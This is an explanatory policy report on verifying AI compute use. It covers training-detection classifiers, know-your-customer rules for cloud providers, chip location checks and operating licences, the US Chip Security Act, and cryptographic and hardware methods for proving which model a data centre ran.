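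Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of these, the classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the samples without having been trained on that disguise. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule to detect the brief power dip during weight updates raised this to at least 98 per cent. But they added the rule to catch that particular disguise, so the higher figure doesn't show how well the method would detect one they hadn't anticipated.

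Disguising a training run is expensive, and the expense may discourage companies more than the risk of detection does. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. At those rates, the chatbot company's 30-day run would take 42 to 98 days on the same chips. The extra time would raise the company's bill and its total chip-hours, which could push that total over a reporting threshold even if the classifier failed to detect the training.

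There is still little evidence about the largest runs, which use thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because their chips have to exchange so much data. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training when it was spread over several chips.

### Checking who the customer is

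A regulator can do little with an estimate of compute without knowing whose compute it is. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, borrowed from banking, require a provider to verify who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Egan and Heim designed a version for compute providers in 2023. A draft US rule of 2024 would have required identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and the US remote-access rule of November 2026 has made suppliers ask similar questions about who uses their chips.

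Egan and Heim would apply the full check only to customers who use roughly as much compute as training the leading models of the day took. In 2023 that meant GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of projects. They set no specific FLOP threshold and wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly, since more efficient training would be a reason to lower it and better protection against AI's dangers would be a reason to raise it.

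A customer above the threshold would have to supply its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of its directors. It would also identify its key staff and "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the company or has substantial control over it. For each of these people, the provider would record a full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number. The provider would also check the details against government registers, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and find out whether the customer planned to rent any of it to others.

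The provider would keep a running total of chip-hours to see which customers were approaching the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the provider assumes 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip-hour then counts as 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and a customer reaches the threshold after about 6.9 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent. With 10,000 chips running day and night, the chatbot company would trigger the first warning after about 14 days and the second after 23, and would reach the threshold after 29. If it had not completed the identity check by then, the provider would cut it off. The provider needs only its own billing records for this, so it never has to look at the company's code or data.

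Most customers of this size would be checked before they started, because renting thousands of chips takes planning and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team.

Providers would also report certain "high-risk" customers to the government. The warning signs Egan and Heim suggest include being on a US trade blacklist, having funding from an unclear source, having a director with a post at a research institution in a "country of concern", and transferring large amounts of data to or from such a country. Looking for these signs involves more than checking a company's identity.

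A duty to report needs penalties to enforce it. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but Egan and Heim note that few did so until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

### Split jobs, private data centres and shell companies

AI developers could avoid attention by splitting a training run across providers, as some bank customers do by breaking a large deposit into several small ones. The chatbot company could run half of its job at one provider, then take the partly trained model to another. Each provider would count 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 52 per cent of the threshold, which is enough for a first warning but not for a check. With three providers, each would count 35 per cent and nobody would receive a warning.

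Heim and colleagues think it would be difficult to avoid the threshold by splitting a run among providers. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If a government sets the threshold just above the current generation, the developer of the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each, and there may not be ten with enough spare chips. This is a good argument about very large runs, but it doesn't apply to a run only slightly over the threshold, such as the chatbot company's.

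A provider could catch some of these cases by looking at the rate of use as well as the total. A customer that rents 10,000 chips for ten days has not crossed the threshold, but it is computing fast enough to cross it within a month, and the provider can ask why. Providers could also compare customer lists. US competition law may restrict this, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance and a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest. Each provider would still need to know who its customers really are.

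Many leading AI developers own data centres, and there the compute provider would be checking itself. Close partnerships between developers and cloud companies create a milder conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, rules to keep the two businesses independent, and direct inspections. Classification is also less reliable when the developer owns the machines, because it can report false readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method works against such an owner only if the chips protect the readings from tampering. An outside sensor like Gargiulo and Kulp's avoids this problem, but someone has to install it and probably guard it.

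Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, can hide the real customer from any provider. Five partners who each own 20 per cent of a company fall below the 25 per cent mark, so the provider has to find out which of them controls it. Heim and colleagues point to the stricter checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include paying investigators to trace the owners. Such checks would cost far too much to run on every cloud customer, but they may be reasonable for the few that spend tens of millions of dollars.

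### What usage records still reveal

A provider can do all of this without opening a file, but its records reveal a lot about the customer. A competitor who obtained them could learn when a developer began a big training run, how many chips it had and when the run was likely to finish. Internet traffic would show how quickly public use of a new chatbot was growing. Login times and internet addresses show when and where employees work, and the identity check records include the home addresses of the people in charge.

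Readings from the chips can also reveal details of a customer's work. Weiss and colleagues used little more than temperature, power and memory readings to recognise the type of network a customer was training, which a developer may well regard as a trade secret.

More detailed measurements can reveal content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's design and weights from physical traces, and others that reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active. A sensor installed to detect training could therefore be used to read prompts. One precaution would be to take fewer readings. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million a second, but their classifier did almost as well with one in every 256 of those. A regulator could limit sensors to that slower rate, though neither of the 2026 studies tested whether the slower recordings are safe from such attacks.

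## How can a chip report its location or refuse to run without a licence?

Usage records cover only the chips a provider admits to having. Smuggled chips don't appear on an honest provider's bills, and their paperwork may be false. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China with shipping documents for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Location verification checks such documents against a response from the chip itself. An operating licence goes further, because a chip without a valid one stops working or slows down. Companies already use location verification on a modest scale, but operating licences of this kind exist only as designs.

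### How a reply time becomes a distance

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers quickly must be close. A check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge that contains a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark records how long the reply took and checks the signature to confirm which chip answered.
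4. It halves the round-trip time and multiplies by the speed of light. The chip cannot be further away than that.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so even at the speed of light, it could have come from no more than 1,500 km away. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is more than 1,900 km away, so the chip is not in mainland China.

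The true distance is probably much shorter. Internet traffic mostly travels through glass fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight. At fibre speed, the limit would be about 1,000 km. A smuggler might find a faster link, such as a chain of radio towers, but no link can carry a signal faster than light travels in a vacuum.

| Reply time to Singapore | Greatest possible distance | What the reply rules out |
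|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | Everywhere except Singapore and its close neighbours |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | Mainland China |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Beijing, but not Shenzhen |
| 150 milliseconds | 22,500 km | Nowhere on Earth |

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, can't answer a server there in less than 17 milliseconds, however good its connection is. A slow reply proves nothing by itself, since the cause may be a busy network. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberate delays would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which would give officials a reason to investigate.

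Several landmarks can narrow the area, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. If the chip in the example also answers a landmark in Jakarta within 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of the city, which rules out Malaysia as well. According to AI Frontiers, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and officials could rent them from cloud companies.

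The landmarks have to be where their operators say they are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a location test that used public measurement servers as landmarks. Of the 169 that responded, one recorded a round trip of under a millisecond, even though its registered location was much too far away for a signal to travel there and back in that time. Its operator had registered the wrong location. The method discards a measurement that conflicts with most of the others, which is another reason to use many landmarks.

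Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers notes that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and that an owner could fake them. The 2024 paper that set out the delay method for AI chips, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, accepted the loss of precision because an export rule usually needs only the country. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.)

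### Making sure the right chip answers

The timing indicates a chip's location only if that chip sends the reply. A smuggler could ship the chip to China and leave a decoy in Singapore to reply in its place. The signature is meant to prevent this, since only the real chip should hold the secret key. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is part of the chip and very hard to remove.

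Extracting the key from a chip may not be hard enough to stop a government. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in hand. It cites research on focused ion beams and laser microscopes, which might be able to extract the key.

Tee and Happel propose to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In their test, the parts of a chip race one another to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends on the chip and on a random number that the landmark chooses, so an owner can't replay an old answer. They tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better of two runs identified it every time.

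Twenty-four chips are far too few to show that the method could distinguish hundreds of thousands, and nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age or heat up. Each run also took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who found a way to do the calculation 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel through fibre from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. A usable version would need a calculation that is much faster or much harder to speed up.

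### What the check leaves out

A location check exposes very little about the customer's work. The landmark receives a signed number and measures the delay, but it receives no prompts, training data or code and cannot detect whether the chip is training a model or idle. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would not even disclose the chip's exact location.

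For the same reason, location checks can't enforce the American rule on remote access. Chips in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting them.

A chip cannot report its location without power and a connection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that the method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler is likely to divert them. A chip that doesn't respond may be in storage, under repair or smuggled into China. If 1 per cent of 100,000 legally held chips were offline on a given day, officials would have 1,000 chips to account for, so they would have to allow time for repairs before treating a missing response as suspicious.

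Avellar and Grunewald would use location checks first, then send inspectors or ask for a live video tour when something looks wrong. Inspections can also be fooled. The two describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that non-working replicas of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, stood in for machines already on their way to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Non-working replicas can't sign the challenge in a location check, even if their labels fool an inspector.

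### What the tests and cost estimates show

CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for location checks, reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia also demonstrated its own version privately in 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as optional software that estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. These demonstrations are good evidence that existing chips can support location checks without new hardware, but much weaker evidence about how well the checks would work on a very large number of chips whose owners were trying to defeat them.

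The cost looks low. The 2024 IAPS paper estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 32 H100s in 2025. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of location checks by signal delay with physical inspections. It found the signal-delay checks more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably add a small number of inspections to them.

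Staff may cost more than the technology. Carrying out the Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would take the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts the cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That money would pay for writing rules, processing licences and reporting to Congress, so it would not fund many foreign inspections.

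### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest system in use is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. Customers install a program that sends readings from their servers to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It works with Nvidia's three latest generations of data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can confirm a chip's identity by cryptographic attestation only on the two newer generations. Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, therefore lack the signed proof of identity that makes it difficult to use a decoy.

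The program collects more than a location check needs. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs lists readings of power use, heat, how busy the chips and their memory are, and the traffic between machines. Operators want these readings for maintenance, but Weiss and colleagues used much the same readings to recognise types of neural network. Nvidia cannot use the program to switch a chip off.

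Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary product, which limited its value against smuggling because smugglers could decline to use it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

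On 30 November, days before its chief executive faced senators' questions about smuggling, Nvidia extended the requirement to some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these companies must use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, and that Nvidia will also check sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how it would verify locations during an audit. It also didn't disclose any penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

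Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took about the same number into China in 2024 alone, with a range of tens of thousands to a million. The number of enrolled chips is also a poor measure of smuggling, because the companies that enrol are mostly not the ones that divert chips.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

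The Chip Security Act would make some form of check a condition of export. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives within a week. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on 26 March 2026.

The Act would not oblige every chip to answer a landmark. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, allows for four kinds of mechanism:

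- regular audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular certifications by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips
- location checks by signal delay, through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce decides can verify location with significant confidence

The committee's text of March 2026 keeps this approach. Rehman (2026), a critic who supports the bill's aims and has no legal training, writes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text requires only one mechanism, which the Commerce Department chooses. Site visits alone could therefore satisfy the law. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The Super Micro case suggests that this is a serious weakness.

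The deadlines have grown longer since the bill first appeared.

| Step | Deadline in the May 2025 bill | Deadline in the March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce must set up reports of possible diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
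| Exported chips must have the stronger mechanisms | Two years after the assessment, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Two years after the assessment, if Commerce chooses to require them |

If the Act became law this month, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027 and the stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030, though Commerce could move sooner. Avellar and Grunewald think location checks based on signal delay could be in place in about a year, so the first deadline looks achievable.

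The March text has a stricter reporting rule than the 2025 draft, which required an exporter to report only credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The March text requires a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. A chip that did not respond for months would therefore have to be reported even if nobody knew where it was, which partly closes the gap around offline chips.

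Both versions apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that is already abroad and never changes hands appears to fall outside the rule. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but it would not have to.

### Industry objections and progress in Congress

Chip and technology companies have opposed the Act since its first months. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups called the Act's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the association wrote that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Nvidia also worries that tracking will make overseas customers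 lose trust in it, and China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about possible backdoors.

CAIS Action Fund replied that the trade groups had set an impossible condition by asking for proof at global scale before anyone deployed the checks at scale. Nvidia's own position is hard to reconcile with the association's. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's staff had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Infobae, the news site that relayed the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia now requires some customers to use a location tool, which makes it difficult to argue that the idea is unworkable, though critics can still fairly say that nobody has tested it against determined smugglers.

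The Act has not yet become law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. People familiar with the talks told her that the text had changed little and might be released that week. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill. They have done so every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but its final wording could differ from the March text.

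### How an operating licence would work

Even if the Act passes, officials who discover a smuggled chip in Shenzhen will have no way to stop it working. An operating licence would give them one. Petrie has designed a version, which Ansari describes in a survey of hardware controls. It puts small security blocks all over the chip, each of which controls some circuitry that the chip can't work without. In outline, a renewal would go like this:

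1. A block generates a random number from electrical noise, and the chip's owner passes the number to whoever issues licences.
2. The issuer decides whether to renew. If it agrees, it signs a licence for that number with a private key that only it holds.
3. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the chip.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance, and each calculation then uses up some of it.
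5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its circuitry until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from using one licence twice. Whoever holds the private key can issue or refuse licences. That could be the chip's designer, a national regulator or, under a treaty, several governments that must all sign. The issuer can set conditions without seeing the customer's data. It could, for example, refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had failed a location check.

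Suppose each of the chatbot company's 10,000 chips has an allowance of 10^21 operations and a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The allowance lasts about 12 days at full speed and 29 days at 40 per cent of that speed. An idle chip uses none. If the company doesn't renew the allowances in time, its training run stops, because the chips in a large run depend on one another's results.

If thieves stole all 10,000 chips just after a renewal, they could still use them to perform 10^25 operations before the allowance ran out, enough to reach the EU's threshold. A one-day allowance would limit them to about a twenty-ninth of that. But the owner would then need a new licence every day, and a fault at the issuer would stop lawful work within hours.

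Petrie's blocks would take up little of the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Having so many blocks also provides some protection, since the rest would still work if an attacker disabled a few. But Ansari notes that the blocks are spread across the chip's surface with no single tamper-proof barrier around them.

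A second design sends all the chip's instructions and data through one separate processor, which holds the controls and sits inside a sealed case. This is easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in H100s so that a licence sets their maximum count. Ansari considers this the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia built the counters for finding faults and an owner can reach them through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software.

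### Foster's licensing bill

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, has wanted both location tracking and licence checks from the start. In 2025, Reuters reported on plans for a bill that would track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking. Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

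The strongest version of such a law would need hardware that is still years away. Ansari found no working prototypes of on-chip metering, which would count down an allowance, and cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls. Getting enough of the new chips into use would then take about four more years, so if work began in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, a licensing law would have to rely on software and firmware in existing chips, which their owners could alter more easily than hardware controls.

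## How can a computer prove what it ran without revealing the data?

Whoever issues a chip's operating licence can stop the chip, but may still not know what it has been running. Suppose the young chatbot company tells a regulator that its 10,000 chips ran only approved model M during November. The regulator could send staff to read the company's files, but they would see M's secret weights and millions of users' prompts. Engineers have proposed several ways for the company to support its claim without revealing either.

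The claim is that the answers users received came from M and that the chips did nothing else. Most of the methods are much better at showing where an answer came from than at showing that nothing else ran.

Nearly all methods for proving what a computer ran without revealing the data rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. When a regulator approves a model, the company can give the regulator the model's hash, which cryptographers call a commitment. The company can later show that a file is the same model without publishing the file.

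### A sealed area inside the chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to look into. Phones use TEEs to guard fingerprint checks and secret keys, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing", as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how they work. For model M, the process would go roughly like this:

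1. **Isolation.** The chip reserves an area for the company's software and encrypts whatever the software stores in ordinary memory. The data centre's staff can see when the software uses memory, but not what it keeps there.
2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a record that later software can't rewrite. A start-up program does the same for M's weights.
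3. **Signature.** As in a location check, the regulator sends a fresh random number so that the company can't reuse an old reply. The chip signs the record and the number with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified, which produces the attestation.
4. **Outside check.** The regulator verifies the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hashes with those of M and the approved software.

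Each step depends on somebody's honesty or competence.

| Step | Whom the regulator has to trust |
|---|---|
| Isolation | The chip's designer, to have made no serious mistakes, and the data centre's staff, not to attack the hardware |
| Measurement | The engineers who decided what to hash, to have included every file and setting that affects the result |
| Signature | The manufacturer, to have protected its keys and certified only real chips |
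| Outside check | Whoever reviewed the approved software, and whoever turned its source code into the program that runs |

If all of them are trustworthy, the regulator learns that a particular machine started with M and the approved software. The weights, prompts and answers stay hidden, though the timing and volume of traffic may still reveal something about users.

Companies already sell services that work this way. Gloria Z points to designs from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the smaller firm Tinfoil, in which a user's app checks an attestation before it sends a prompt. An auditor could run the same check without seeing anyone's conversation. But the practice is far from universal. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon rent TEEs to cloud customers but don't offer them through their main AI model services, so customers of those services have no attestation to check.

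Large models also need many AI chips, and each chip has to produce its own attestation and encrypt its links to the others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Nvidia's version of this protection covered a single server in April 2025. Nvidia had suggested that it would extend the protection in its next generation of chips.

### What a valid attestation leaves out

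An attestation covers one sealed environment, and a machine can host several. The company could run M in one and an unapproved model in another, and neither environment would have information about the other. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in plans to use TEEs for governance. If the company diverted 1 per cent of its 10,000 chips' capacity, it could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 116 days at full speed, or about 290 days at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed for the chatbot's training.

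A regulator could narrow the gap by requiring an attestation from every chip and comparing the declared work with power draw and network traffic. It could also set surprise tests, such as a quick calculation using M's weights that a chip could not finish in time if the company had replaced M in its memory. Nobody has yet shown how small a hidden share of computing these checks could reliably detect.

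The measurement can also miss settings that change how the software behaves, a danger the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised when it audited WhatsApp's design. An attacker who can alter a setting left out of the hash can change the software's behaviour without breaking any cryptography. Software can also change after the machine starts, so the attested version may not be the version that answers users an hour later.

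Even a complete measurement shows only that the software is unaltered. If the approved program sends every prompt to another server, the attestation will still be valid, but users will have no privacy. Somebody therefore has to read the source code, including the code of any safety filters inside the sealed area, and confirm that it produces the program with the approved hash. This review is harder when the company treats its code as a trade secret.

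### Mathematical proof of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip's manufacturer. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond the statement itself. Here, the statement would be that the model with M's hash produced a particular answer from a particular prompt. The company turns each step of the calculation into equations and combines them. The checker tests the combination at random points, where a false calculation has a negligible chance of passing. The checker doesn't need M's weights or a special chip.

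Proving what a computer ran without revealing the data takes a great deal of extra computing. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). (Parameters are mostly weights, and their number measures a model's size.) Newer systems are much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for a text of 4,096 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The proof cost about 6.4 cents. Across the models Solberg tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation.

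FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, handles a far larger model of about 400 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts its slowdown at about 71 to 93 times, but uses a different baseline. It compares the time per chip with the time an ordinary system takes to process a prompt before it starts to reply.

At Solberg's ratio, the chatbot company would need another 410,000 to 500,000 chips to prove everything that its 10,000 chips produced. If it instead proved only a random sample of one answer in 1,000, chosen by users' apps, the extra load would be 4 to 5 per cent. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its answers, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it, as long as the company couldn't predict which answers the apps would pick.

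In both Solberg's and Song's designs, whoever checks the proof also has the prompt and the answer. This is harmless when users check their own conversations, but a regulator who checked the same proofs would be reading private messages. The regulator would do better to rely on users' apps to report failures, or to send test prompts that look like ordinary ones.

*Sable*'s proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 would be enough to leak secret weights. The system therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights are already public. FlashProve does hide the weights.

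Rounding is another difficulty. AI chips round off numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order of addition. A proof needs a calculation with one exact result, so *Sable* and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. In one of Solberg's tests, this version chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. A regulator would have to approve the whole-number version of M, and the company would have to serve that version to its users.

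Song's design allows for ordinary rounding and checks random pieces of the calculation. Under its default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation behind every response and still pass. Lowering the share that can be skipped from 50 to 10 per cent makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

Proofs of training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a check on 512 tokens took about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, checking a trillion tokens on the same equipment would take about 8,000 years, so a regulator could check only a tiny sample.

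None of these proofs can show that the cluster *only* ran M. Song points out that a proof establishes that the provider holds a valid calculation, but doesn't show which chip performed it. The company could use a few hundred chips to answer users and produce proofs while the rest trained a new model.

### Re-running a sample on neutral ground

It is often cheaper to repeat a calculation than to prove it. MIRI's proposal to re-run a sample of a data centre's logged work raised the problem that the inspectors would need the customer's code and data. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would do the re-running in a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together. If the chatbot company's claim were part of a treaty between two countries, the check could go as follows:

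1. The company's cluster produces a hash of each job's code, model, inputs and outputs, and the other country receives the hashes.
2. The other country picks some of the jobs at random.
3. The company sends the real files for those jobs, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the earlier hashes, then repeat the work.
5. The data centre releases only the verdict.

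The other country learns whether the sampled jobs were what the company said they were, but it doesn't see M or any prompts. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but both have to trust the building, its staff and its machines with secrets that intelligence agencies very much want. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "a tall order", and nobody has built such a place.

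Rounding is also a problem here, because an honest re-run may differ slightly from the original. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) stores a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results and allows for small differences. The fingerprint uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and checking it is significantly faster than producing the answer. The checker must have the model, so the check can be done inside a neutral data centre but not by ordinary users of a secret model.

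A company could still leave jobs out of its declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the network cables to capture the cluster's traffic, so that the other side can later compare it with the declared work. Harack and colleagues think separate devices of this kind could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, though they say the cost and difficulty of large-scale use are unknown. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a cheat could get around a gateway by hiding the weights of a forbidden model inside innocent-looking outputs, so it recommends collecting evidence from inside the cluster too.

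### A second processor beside the AI chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design for collecting that inside evidence automatically. It relies on the separate processor in a sealed case that could also enforce operating licences. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this the "guarantee processor" and propose using it to check the work of one or more AI chips in the same case. The processor's design would be open source so that anyone could look for hidden functions.

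In the strongest version, a part called the interlock controls the only way in or out of the enclosure. This is an advantage over a TEE because a second, undeclared job would also have to pass through the interlock. To check the claim about M, the guarantee processor could compare the hash of the incoming weights with M's. It could also repeat randomly chosen pieces of the AI chip's arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip for this. The processor would then sign a certificate that the AI chip had followed the rule, and the prompts would not have to leave the enclosure in readable form.

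The same hardware could count the operations that went into a trained model, even when thousands of chips shared the work. A single running total could count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, though the two chips have performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip and send the full list with the data. The receiver compares that list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip, so no operation is counted twice. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

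A developer might evade the count by stopping at the limit, saving the half-trained model and feeding it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could vouch for the origin of large files, or that the system could refuse files less than about three months old. Under the age rule, a developer limited to 10^26 FLOP per run would need more than two years to reach 10^27.

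All of this would use some of the data centre's computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between chips would take about 3 per cent of an H100's capacity, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11 per cent. They think developers would ordinarily accept a 1 to 2 per cent rise in costs, or perhaps 5 per cent if regulations required it, so the design would probably have to leave memory traffic unencrypted. The guarantee processor also can't determine whether a user who asks M to find a flaw in a bank's software wants to repair it or exploit it.

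FlexHEG is unfinished. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power readings, which is far from a sealed device that controls everything entering a chip.

### The mechanisms that treaties need are the least mature

The routes differ in what they would tell the verifier about model M and in how much of the technology exists.

| Route | What the verifier learns | What stays hidden | What exists in late 2026 |
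|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | Which model and software a machine started with | Weights, prompts and answers, unless the approved software leaks them | Commercial services, but no proven way to account for a whole cluster |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That M produced a given answer | M's weights | Research systems that take tens of times as long as the original work |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the sampled jobs match the declarations | Everything about the jobs except the verdict | Some of the software, but no neutral data centre |
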